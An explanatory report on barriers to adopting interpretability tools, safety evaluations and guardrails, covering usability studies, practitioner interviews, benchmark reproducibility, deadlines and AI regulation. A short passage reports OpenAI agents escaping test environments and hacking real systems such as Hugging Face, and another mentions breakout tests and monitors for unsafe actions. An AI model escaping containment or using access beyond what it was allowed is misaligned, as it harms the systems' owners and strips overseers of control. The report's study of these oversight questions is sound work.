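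PatchLens scored 59.1 out of 100 for usability, below the usual benchmark of 68. Its users complained more about navigating the interface, while users of Transformer Explainer complained more about jargon. This suggests a better interface could still help beginners a good deal.

These participants were not engineers. The researchers chose the tool, paid participants for about an hour's work with it, and excluded anyone with a formal AI background. The study is evidence that beginners can operate activation patching, but it does not show whether engineers would adopt it.

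### Charts that people trusted too much

The best evidence on misreading is older and concerns simpler models. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied data scientists using two tools that show how much each input contributed to a prediction. One of them, SHAP, can explain a model that is too complicated to read directly. For a yes-or-no prediction, it typically splits the logarithm of the odds (log-odds) into a baseline and one score per input:

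log-odds = baseline + *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ

The other tool builds a generalized additive model (GAM), which is simple enough to show as one curve for each input. Neither tool uses activations.

Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about problems they often faced at work. They then planted examples of these problems in census data that a model used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a strange spike at that age in the charts.

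Eleven data scientists explored the data and the model with one of the two tools. On average they noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Only four caught the false ages. One participant saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Two people instead trusted the tool too little, largely dismissing it because it explained less than they had expected.

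The researchers then surveyed people with machine learning experience and got 197 usable responses. Some respondents saw the real charts, and others saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. The two groups were about equally confident that the explanations were reasonable. People who saw the mislabeled charts had less confidence in the model itself, but they were about as willing to release it. Overall, about two-thirds of respondents leaned toward releasing the model.

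Depending on the chart, only 2% to 6% of participants could accurately describe what the score axis meant, and about half didn't understand it at all. Many mistook the scores for the model's predictions.

People read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts. People with more machine learning experience read the charts better and were less willing to release the model.

The survey may exaggerate the problem, since respondents looked at fixed charts of somebody else's model and nothing depended on their answers. But people in the smaller study could examine the data themselves, and they still missed most of the problems. An engineer who opens a dashboard that another team built would be in a similar position.

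### Explaining language models at work

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who explain language software in their jobs. All of them had used SHAP or LIME, a similar tool that changes words in a text and measures how the prediction shifts. Eleven said their methods were insufficient for their goals.

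Some of their complaints were about usability, such as libraries that nobody maintained. Others were more fundamental. The usual methods were too demanding to use on the largest language models, and interviewees struggled to judge the quality of the tools' output because they had no correct explanations to compare it with. The study did not test whether anybody misread an explanation, and 15 people are too few to show how common these problems are.

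Their most common reason for using explanations was to justify a model's decisions to other people. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) heard much the same from 22 practitioners at 20 companies, many of whom said that persuading colleagues to trust a model often took precedence over understanding it themselves. Someone who needs an explanation to convince a manager has little reason to look for flaws in a plausible one, and the manager may be unable to check it.

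### How the tools measure up

The third part of Whitten and Tygar's definition of usability, that users avoid dangerous errors, applies to interpretability tools when a wrong explanation leads someone to release a model or dismiss a warning.

| Intended users should... | Patching libraries | PatchLens | SHAP and similar tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know what they must do | Specialists mostly do | Beginners need a guided tutorial | Often no; they accept charts without further checks |
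| Work out how to do it | Yes, for specialists | Partly; many find the interface awkward | Partly; GAM charts are easier than SHAP |
| Avoid dangerous errors | No; bugs and bad settings can pass unnoticed | Not tested directly | No; most people missed planted problems |
| Be willing to keep using it | Probably, for specialists | Unknown | Apparently, despite low satisfaction |

Interpretability tools do worst on the third part of the usability definition in "Why Johnny Can't Encrypt", that users don't make dangerous errors. PGP failed there too, but when participants encrypted the itinerary with the wrong keys, the campaign team told them it was unreadable. An engineer who misreads an interpretability tool may get no such warning.

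An encryption mistake can come to light when the recipient can't open the email, but a wrong explanation of a model can look right indefinitely. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) cites a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some popular explanation methods in image recognition were insensitive to whether the model had been trained. Failed experiments are also hard to interpret, because a beginner who patches an activation and sees no change in the output can't tell whether the information is somewhere else, the prompts are badly chosen or the software is broken.

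Experts sometimes disagree about which explanations are wrong. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* warns of an "interpretability illusion" that can arise when researchers patch only part of an activation. The patch may change the answer through a pathway the model normally doesn't use. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even good explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They attribute the examples to how the other team trained and evaluated its method.

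Users can create some of the missing feedback themselves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for several results that agree. Patching a component should restore the behavior, disabling it should destroy the behavior, and both effects should hold for new prompts. Patching unrelated activations should have no such effect. These checks would catch many of the mistakes described above, but each requires more runs, and an engineer with a deadline can skip them without anything visibly failing. Kaur and colleagues could count the problems people missed only because the researchers had planted them, and an engineer inspecting a real model has no such list to check against.

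## What keeps product teams from using safety evaluations and guardrails?

Product developers build on models that somebody else trained, and often can't see inside them. They can still run safety evaluations on the finished product and put guardrails around it. Most teams do some testing, but they often can't say what a good result would be or what to do about a bad one.

### How teams test now

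The most detailed recent account is *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Their employers ranged from tiny startups to Fortune 500 companies, and their products included a system for writing up medical conversations. The interviews covered all kinds of product testing, not just safety.

Seventeen of the 19 collected feedback from users, and 15 consulted experts such as lawyers. Twelve started with "vibe checks", trying some prompts and judging the answers by feel. Thirteen had tried automated tests, but only three used a second language model as a judge, as Petri does. Nobody reported running a large standard benchmark on a finished product, and one practitioner called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their purposes.

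Other studies find little formal testing. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) looked at AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. In its case studies, 75% of teams had no set of test tasks with expected answers and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between live versions. An earlier study at Microsoft, cited by van der Maden and colleagues, found that only 36.3% of teams had proper ways to evaluate their language-model products.

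Van der Maden and colleagues see vibe checks as a necessary response to unpredictable models, not just a stopgap until better measures arrive. That seems right for judging tone or usefulness, but less so for catching rare dangerous answers. If a product gives one harmful answer per 1,000 prompts, a tester who tries 50 typical prompts has only about a 5% chance of seeing one.

### Scores that lead nowhere

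Seventeen of the 19 practitioners had trouble turning results into improvements, a problem the researchers call the results-actionability gap. One team measured "groundedness", or how well a chatbot's answers were supported by the customer's documents. When a team member asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5, the best answer was to "monitor for trends". Nobody would say whether they would withdraw the product over a bad score.

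It helps to follow a question through a chatbot of this kind:

1. A search program looks for relevant passages in the documents.
2. The product combines those passages, the question and some standing instructions into a prompt.
3. The model writes an answer.
4. A person or a second model judges whether the passages support the answer.

A low score could mean that the search found the wrong passages, the instructions were vague, the model ignored what it was given, or the judge made mistakes. If the team can adjust six settings with three options each, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible versions of the product. The researchers recommend changing one setting at a time, which takes only 12 tests beyond the original. But this can miss a problem that goes away only when two settings change together, and one practitioner said problems often came from a combination of parts.

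Chance makes the results harder still to interpret, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Say that a team tests two versions on *n* separate questions each, and both really pass a share *p* of the time. The measured difference between them will usually fall within

± 1.96 · √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

When two versions of a model each answer about half of 50 questions correctly, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 20 percentage points, so a rise from 50% to 65% could easily be luck. With 1,000 questions the margin shrinks to about 4 points, but somebody has to write the questions and grade the answers. Using the same questions for both versions usually narrows the margin.

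Comments from users can be just as hard to act on. One tester found a training chatbot patronizing, which its developers had not noticed. They took the complaint seriously but couldn't tell from it whether to change the chatbot's instructions, its persona or the length of its replies.

The gap may help explain why teams abandon evaluations, but the study did not follow any team to find out. It may also have missed teams that had given up on formal testing. The researchers recruited the 19 practitioners through professional networks, social media and industry conferences, so the participants probably cared more about evaluation than most.

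### No agreement on what counts as good

Thirteen practitioners struggled to define what to measure or what result would be acceptable. One described a music service that wanted to block inappropriate content. An ordinary list of banned words was of little use, because song lyrics contain all of them and one artist is called Child Abuse. Another practitioner's team chose groundedness mainly because colleagues objected to it least.

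One practitioner complained that the available evaluation frameworks were academic and that nobody had tested them in products. Learning them often took more effort than it was worth, so the team built its own methods but had little confidence in them.

Product teams have no agreed standard for how often a homework helper may give a wrong answer, or how blunt a medical chatbot should be. Developers who use cryptographic libraries rarely have this problem, because cryptographers largely agree on which algorithms and settings are safe.

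### What developers do about safety

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked about safety specifically in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. They interviewed 18 developers who build on pre-trained models, surveyed another 86, and categorized 874 reports from a public database of AI incidents. Some of these developers had downloaded their models and trained them further, so they had more access to the model than a team that rents one.

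Fourteen of the 18 said they tested their models for safety. Some combined automated scores with human review, while others tried a few random questions. Only five mentioned looking into a model's known risks, and eight relied on their models' suppliers to have followed good safety practices. The suppliers may well have tested the models carefully, but they couldn't have tested products that hadn't been built yet.

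Most survey respondents agreed with nearly every barrier the researchers listed. For example, 85% agreed that benchmarks and evaluation methods were lacking, 83% that they lacked staff, and 74% that they lacked money or time. Fewer, 64%, agreed that safety measures come at the expense of performance. The statements came from the interviews, and respondents could agree with all of them, so I wouldn't use these figures to rank the barriers.

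Only five of the 18 interviewees brought up malicious use of their software, but 87% of survey respondents rated it very or extremely important when the researchers asked. The students who stored passwords in plain text also needed a prompt before they thought about security. Survey respondents said they tested somewhat less often for misuse than for bad behavior by the model itself.

About 28% of the reported incidents involved malicious use, and 31% involved careless or unintended use, such as firing employees on a program's advice without human review. An incident could count in more than one category. The database also covers products such as self-driving cars, and the interviewees may not have built any of the systems in it. Still, guardrails are one of the main defenses against malicious users, and a team that doesn't think about such users has little reason to install them.

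### How many products have guardrails?

There seems to be no academic or official count of how many deployed products use guardrails. The nearest figure comes from Gao and colleagues, who found that seven of their 18 interviewees filtered the model's inputs or outputs. One used simple text patterns to remove private information, and another mentioned Llama Guard, a language model that screens text for unsafe content.

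Even if the 18 interviewees were a random sample, the true share could be from about 20% to 60%. Some interviewees may also have used filters without mentioning them. The survey can't narrow the range, because the researchers asked only about practices that at least half the interviewees had brought up. Anyone counting guardrails will also have to decide whether to include the model supplier's filters, which a product team may not have chosen or even noticed.

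Some guardrails take time to learn because they use their own languages. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, describes two open-source examples. Guardrails AI is based on its own dialect of XML, a format for structured text, and NeMo Guardrails introduces a language called Colang for controlling conversations. Learning a new language is a nuisance for a programmer who only wants to stop a shopping assistant from discussing medicine, but nobody seems to have measured how many teams give up for this reason.

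### Safety tests that don't run

A team that doesn't want to write its own safety tests can download a benchmark. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) checked whether 31 such benchmarks work. The benchmarks test language models for made-up answers, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), or prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. Two doctoral researchers separately tried to run each benchmark on a powerful server, with up to four hours for setup and debugging. The study kept the better of the two results.

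| Result | Benchmarks (of 31) |
|---|---|
| Ran as supplied | 12 (39%) |
| Ran after the testers fixed something | 9 |
| Did not run | 3 |
| Had no public code to run | 7 |

Only five benchmarks (16%) had flawless installation guides. Even the benchmarks that worked took about two hours on average to debug and run. A product developer with less experience and a less powerful computer would probably need longer.

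Many of the failures came from changes in other people's software. In version 1.0 of its Python library, for instance, OpenAI replaced the command for sending a prompt to a model:

```python
# Before version 1.0
openai.ChatCompletion.create(...)

# From version 1.0
client.chat.completions.create(...)
```

Some benchmarks used the old command but didn't list the version of the library they needed. This mistake produces an error message, unlike the update that silently broke interpretability experiments. But one of the two testers fixed it by rewriting the commands, while the other added code to make the old ones work. Two companies that report scores on the same benchmark may therefore have run slightly different tests.

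Chu and colleagues also found that researchers cited benchmarks more often per day when the code ran as supplied than when no code was accessible. They found no such advantage for benchmarks whose code needed fixing, but they didn't show that benchmarks with working code were cited more often than these. Citations are an imperfect measure of use, because researchers can cite benchmarks they haven't run, and product teams can run benchmarks without publishing papers. Citations were also strongly correlated with the fame of a benchmark's authors, so this is weak evidence that easier setup leads to more use.

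The benchmarks date from November 2022 to November 2024, and newer ones may be better. AI coding assistants can now fix many version conflicts, but they can't make a benchmark relevant. One developer told Gao and colleagues that the public benchmarks often didn't match the subject areas that mattered to a project.

### Two earlier studies

Researchers had seen several of these problems before chatbots became common. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched 11 industry practitioners use IBM's AIF360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn, which measure whether a model treats groups of people differently and are meant to reduce the difference. The participants had built a model to predict which students needed tutoring.

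Both toolkits worked best for yes-or-no predictions. Seven participants had set out to predict a number, and five of them changed the problem to suit the software. Most participants copied code from the examples, and only one tried to work out whether the choices in that code suited the task. The sessions were short, which may have encouraged shortcuts, but participants said they would do the same at work. In an accompanying survey, 14 of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem.

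Here, teams use the tool but use it wrongly. A good example is not enough to prevent this, because a fairness measure that suits one school's tutoring program may be wrong for a bank.

In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about attacks on machine learning, such as subtly altering an input so that the model misclassifies it. Only one had put a defense in place, and nearly half had not heard of such attacks. One participant whose company offered its models through a public interface thought an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems, although access to the public interface could have been enough.

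Even if participants had known about the danger, they would still have faced other obstacles. Several thought protecting the model was somebody else's job, often the security team's, although some had never worked with that team. Projects were short of time and money, and some companies would not accept a defense that made their predictions less accurate. None of the participants knew of a ready-made tool, and many wanted defenses to come with the libraries they already used.

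A lack of tools is a weaker excuse than it was in 2023, because programmers can now download several guardrail packages, including Guardrails AI, which works with LangChain, a popular toolkit for building on language models. Awareness may be higher too, although Gao and colleagues asked about a much broader set of risks. Defining success has probably become harder, because products now write open-ended text. A fairness toolkit can calculate how much more often a model is wrong about girls than about boys, but there is no standard formula for measuring whether text is patronizing.

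### Which barriers do security tools share?

| Barrier for product teams | Counterpart among security tools |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks need repairs before they run | Slow setup and poor documentation for scanners and secret-management tools |
| People copy examples that don't fit their problem | Programmers paste insecure code from the web |
| Nobody is clearly responsible | Most German firms surveyed had no clear process for checking finished code |
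| Teams trust the supplier to handle safety | Email users assume their provider handles security |
| Results don't show what to change | Partial: scanners suggest poor fixes, but usually identify the line |
| The same test can give different results | No close counterpart: most scanners repeat the same warnings for the same code |
| The team has not decided what counts as good enough | No close counterpart: experts have mostly settled which encryption is safe |

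The first four barriers might be eased by familiar remedies, such as working examples, a named person in charge, and guardrails that are on by default. For nearly every customer, a supplier could block requests for help with cyberattacks. But it can't decide how cautious a particular medical chatbot should be, because that depends on who uses the chatbot and what else they could consult.

While PGP's users usually knew what they wanted to keep secret, a product team may not know what it wants until its members argue about it, and better software can't do that for them.

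One practitioner interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues starts by listing what the product must never do. Each item becomes a requirement, and each test is tied to one or more requirements, so when a test fails, the team can see which requirement the product has broken. The team still has to find the cause, but it has already agreed that the failure matters. This is one person's account, and nobody has compared such teams with others, but a team can try this approach without installing anything.

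## How much do deadlines and rules matter compared with design?

A product team may agree on what to test and have a tool that works, yet still skip the test because they don't expect the results to be worth the effort. A new rule or a later release date may then do more than an easier tool to get the team to run the test.

### When ignoring advice is rational

*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) makes this argument about ordinary computer users. It argues that the effort of following most security advice outweighs the benefit to users. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, was responding to the view that users were lazy, which people often expressed when users chose weak passwords and ignored warnings.

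One of his examples is an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim 10 hours to clear up. The average loss is 360 seconds per user per year, or just under one second a day. If following advice against this attack takes each user longer than that each day, the advice wastes more time than the attack, even if it works perfectly.

Banks also seemed to absorb almost all of the financial loss, and US rules capped a customer's liability at $50 for unauthorized transfers reported within two days. Customers who learned to spot fake banking sites were therefore spending their own time mostly to save their banks money.

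Herley acknowledged that there was little data on how often attacks happen or how much harm they do. That makes his conclusion less certain, but it also means the people giving the advice could not show it was worthwhile.

In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) found similar reasoning inside companies. They asked 17 employees of two large firms why they did or didn't follow security policies. The answers depended largely on how much compliance burdened or benefited the individual employee. They argued that people will put only a limited amount of effort into security, which they called the compliance budget. Past that limit people comply less, so employers should save the effort for the rules that matter most.

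Seventeen interviews can't show where the threshold lies or whether AI engineers have a similar one. If they do, a new safety check counts toward that threshold along with every security and privacy rule the team already follows, so even an easy check could push engineers past it.

### A check that does not pay the team

Suppose a safety check costs a team $10,000 a year in working time and reduces expected losses from accidents by $20,000. Customers and the public bear 90% of those losses, so the team saves only $2,000.

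Call the cost *C*, the reduction in losses *B*, and the team's share of the losses *s*. The check is worth doing for everyone together if *C* < *B*, but it pays the team only if

*C* < *sB*

The table shows what happens if a better tool halves the effort, or if the team has to bear half of the losses.

| Situation | Cost | Losses the team avoids | Team's net gain | Everyone's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
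| Original check | $10,000 | $2,000 | −$8,000 | $10,000 |
| Half the effort | $5,000 | $2,000 | −$3,000 | $15,000 |
| Team bears half the losses | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Both changes | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |

The check is worth doing for everyone taken together, and halving the effort makes it more so, but the team still does better by skipping it because most of the benefit goes to other people. Herley's cases differ because the advice was not worth the effort for users as a whole.

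Better design would be enough on its own only if it cut the cost by more than 80%, to below $2,000. That's possible if somebody else sets up the check and it runs automatically, much like encryption in WhatsApp. If the check is on by default, skipping it may even take more effort than running it. *Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) also describes this advantage of secure defaults.

A deadline has the opposite effect. If an hour in launch week is worth three ordinary hours, the simplified check costs $15,000, more than the original check costs in a quiet month.

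A rule can close the gap by penalizing skipped checks. The expected penalty must exceed $8,000 for the original check to be worth running. If inspectors catch one skipped check in ten, the fine must be more than $80,000 for the original check, but just over $30,000 is enough for the simplified one. A fine too small to get engineers to run the original check can therefore be large enough for the simplified one.

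The example leaves out professional pride and the influence of colleagues, which may lead engineers to do checks that don't pay. It also assumes the team knows how large the benefit is. A $20,000 reduction in expected losses could mean a one-in-five chance of preventing a $100,000 accident, or a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a $20 billion disaster. A team could estimate the chance of the small accident from experience, but it would mostly be guessing about the disaster.

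### What researchers know about deadlines

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019) reviewed 102 papers, including experiments and case studies. Most of the high-quality studies reported that developers under time pressure were more productive but produced lower-quality work. Tight deadlines affected algorithmic tasks more severely, and there was some evidence that the effect depended on people's knowledge. The pressure usually came from errors in estimating a project's cost.

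Counting studies shows the direction of an effect but not its size, so we can't use it to estimate how many more flaws to expect if a manager cuts a week from the schedule.

Evidence from other kinds of work is mixed. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) lists "time pressure increases errors" among the hypotheses that need more evidence, or evidence from software work in particular. One study of auditors found that time pressure did more damage on complex tasks, while a simulation of office work found no loss of accuracy when demands rose.

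The more important gap for AI tools is that lower-quality work under a deadline doesn't show that developers also skip safety checks. A developer in a hurry might write worse code and still run every required test. The experiments with cryptographic libraries and secret-management tools don't show this either, because they didn't compare short deadlines with long ones.

It would be useful to test deadlines and design in the same experiment, which nobody seems to have done. Researchers could randomly assign each developer a short or long deadline and an easy or awkward version of the same safety tool, then count how many people in each of the four groups ran the tool.

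### Shorter testing at OpenAI

The best-known case of a deadline shortening AI safety tests dates from April 2025. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 but only days for the newer o3, according to a Financial Times investigation summarized in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with competitors such as Google, Meta and xAI. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the investigation relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who also described less thorough tests and fewer resources. One current tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

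OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke, who was in charge of preparing for severe risks, disagreed, saying that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", The Decoder reported. Automated tests can do in hours what might take people weeks, so the drop from months to days overstates how much testing was lost. But automation doesn't explain why testers complained of too little time. The case suggests that skilled people with good access to a model can still test it less than they think they should, though it does not show that the shorter tests missed a particular danger.

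The main dispute in 2026 is about how OpenAI supervised its tests, not how long they took. That summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments and hacked real systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that California sued in November, alleging that OpenAI put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" and tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has ruled on these claims.

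### Checks that companies require of themselves

Many AI companies have promised to carry out certain checks regardless of their release schedules. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares these promises in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found safeguards for released models in 12 companies' policies and capability thresholds in nine. A capability threshold is a level of ability, for example at hacking, that triggers stronger safeguards.

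OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches the "High" threshold before releasing it. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, but top management can reject its recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. The people who want to meet a release date may therefore also be able to overrule the group.

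These promises have recently had visible effects. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for cybersecurity for the first time, so the model needed stronger safeguards. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further. It said companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run, in which a model practices tasks and learns from scores, on a frontier model. Full safety cases are still a goal, which the paper calls an "aspirational north star". A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

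OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees, and release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, for example, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards. OpenAI also acknowledged that demanding stronger evidence slows releases.

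The schedule seems to have shortened the tests in April 2025, but in 2026 the tests delayed a release. The Hugging Face attack in July, the models' growing ability to hack, and new legal powers in Europe from August probably contributed more to this change than easier tools did. These three developments came too close together for us to separate their effects.

Most of this is OpenAI's own account, though the company has begun to let outsiders check some of its work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR and three other organizations that will examine its models and monitoring from inside. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had said he would grant.

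### What the law requires

Some checks are now legal duties. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Place | Status | Main duties for developers of the most advanced models |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Enforceable since August 2, 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 | Evaluate models, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents |
| California | In force since January 1, 2026 | Publish a report before each release; large developers also summarize their risk assessments; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
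| New York | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Publish safety protocols and report critical incidents |
| Illinois | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with the main duties from 2028 | Similar to California, plus a yearly independent audit |

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, order changes or a withdrawal, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office has started to use its powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

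The American penalties are much smaller. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), New York and Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The heavier duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. For them, the maximum first fine is less than one day's revenue, while the EU's 3% is about 11 days' revenue. An American fine could therefore cost less than postponing an important launch, although bad publicity and lawsuits would add to the cost.

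The state rules may also change, since the US federal government has opposed them, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

California's law lets companies design their own safety practices, while government bodies verify what they claim. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason for a law not to name particular tools, which may soon be out of date. But if the law names no tools, a company can comply without adopting any new ones.

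Most product developers are outside these laws. The three state laws cover only companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so they don't apply to a startup that builds a homework helper on another company's model. The EU requires chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, but that rule doesn't require safety tests. The EU's stricter rules for high-risk uses would cover more products, but lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Until then, many product teams will decide about safety checks much like the team in the example, with no penalty for skipping them.

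### Do mandates only produce paperwork?

Critics of mandates worry that people will do the minimum needed to pass. Password rules are a discouraging precedent, because a password can meet them without being strong. Herley cites a 2007 study in which users still chose the weakest passwords they could get away with, much as they had three decades earlier.

Threatening to punish people may not help much. *Comply or die is dead* analyzes interviews with 126 employees about why they had broken security policies, and points to a perceived conflict between security and productive work. An engineer who sees a safety review as an obstacle to shipping might choose a test the model is sure to pass. Product teams already struggle to act on their test results, so they could easily come to treat the finished report as the goal.

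The law may also have changed what AI companies publish more than what their engineers do. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its existing practices meet the California and EU rules, and said some of its internal practices went beyond those rules. If so, those laws can't be the main reason for the extra practices.

A company that has to do a check has a reason to pay for a better way of doing it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI expanded its monitoring, partly with probes, when it tightened its own safety standards in August 2026. One of its outside assessors, Goodfire, is an interpretability company. Illinois will create work for auditors from 2028. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that California needs to strengthen the field of organizations that evaluate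 AI, which suggests that the rules have arrived before there is enough capacity to check compliance.

Under password rules, nobody checked whether each password was good, whereas an AI safety reviewer can ask how a test works and hold up a release if the answer is poor. But if reviewers accept any neatly completed report, companies will mostly want tools that produce reports cheaply.

Reviewers could instead check whether a test can find a problem. OpenAI does something like this when it has teams of its models try to break out of their test environments. A reviewer could also plant a known fault in a copy of a model and see whether the company's usual test detects it. A test chosen only because the model would pass it would probably miss the fault.

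## Are interpretability tools unused because they are hard, or because they do not help enough?

PGP's encryption worked whenever people used it correctly, so anyone who gave up on it lost real protection. Experts still disagree about how much interpretability tools reveal, even when experts are the ones using them. If a tool reveals little, engineers who ignore it are not making a mistake. A rule could make them run it, and an easier interface could get them answers faster, but neither would make the answers more informative.

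### Why the answers are hard to check

Researchers can't check a sparse autoencoder's features directly, because nobody has a list of the concepts that a real model uses. They often check how well the autoencoder rebuilds the original activations instead. A common measure is explained variance:

1 − (squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (total variation of the original activations)

A perfect copy scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0.

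*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested explained variance on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though their explained variance was about 71%. The exact figures may not carry over to real models, but an autoencoder can score well on this measure while missing most of the features it is supposed to find.

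Experts also disagree about which parts of a model to study. Sparse autoencoders became popular partly because neurons, the individual units inside a layer, seemed to respond to too many unrelated things. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will respond.

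The newest tools are still changing. Anthropic's J-lens is a technique for reading the concepts in a model's middle layers, using an average over many positions in many texts. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented a new version in *Circuits Updates* because noisy positions had been corrupting that average. An engineer could reasonably wait for such tools to stabilize before adopting them.

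### Difficulty or lack of results?

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) discuss both explanations in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. One barrier they name is technical complexity, since users need to understand a model's internals deeply and learn specialized libraries. Another is that most methods require access to the model's weights, which many companies keep private. But they argue that the field mainly lacks a habit of judging interpretability research by its practical results.

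They call research actionable if it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability. They rate it by how precisely it specifies an action and how well that action has been tested. Researchers have little incentive to do well on either count, because they can publish a new method without showing that it is useful. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

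Orgad and colleagues particularly object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". They want researchers to compare the methods with prompting and ordinary training too.

Some researchers reply that interpretability is basic science and that nobody can predict which discoveries will be useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this argument for individual projects, but not as a reason for the whole field to stop tracking its practical results.

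This is a position paper, so it doesn't measure how many engineers each barrier stops. It suggests that the barriers interact. It argues that outsiders rarely adopt these methods, "especially when simpler alternatives exist".

### A test to separate the explanations

Let *g* be what a tool gains over the best simple alternative, and *e* the extra effort it takes, both in hours of work. The tool is worth using if

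*g* > *e*

Suppose activation patching would save an engineer 10 hours of debugging compared with trying different prompts, but takes 15 hours to learn and set up. It would become worthwhile if a better interface cut those 15 hours to 5. But if trying prompts finds the cause just as quickly, activation patching saves no debugging time (*g* is zero), and the engineer has no reason to switch even if the tool takes no effort to learn and set up.

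Specialists have already learned the tools, so *e* is small for them, and we can use their choices to separate the two explanations. If the tools are too hard, specialists should use them while others don't, and an easier interface should raise use among the others. If the tools don't help enough, even specialists should prefer something simpler.

### Steering a model

*AxBench* is one of the broadest comparisons between interpretability tools and simpler methods. It mainly concerns steering, which means changing a model's behavior by altering its activations while it runs. In the simplest version, the software adds a list of numbers *w*, which stands for a concept, to the activation *h*:

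*h*_new = *h* + *αw*

The number *α* sets the strength. If *w* represents the Golden Gate Bridge, the model should start to mention the bridge in its answers. A sparse autoencoder is one way to find *w*. An easier method, difference in means, averages the activations from texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average from texts that don't.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested these and other methods on 500 concepts with two of Google's Gemma 2 models, which have about 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, the model had to answer ordinary requests while working the concept in. A second language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept (*c*), its relevance to the request (*r*) and its fluency (*f*). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

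3 / (1/*c* + 1/*r* + 1/*f*)

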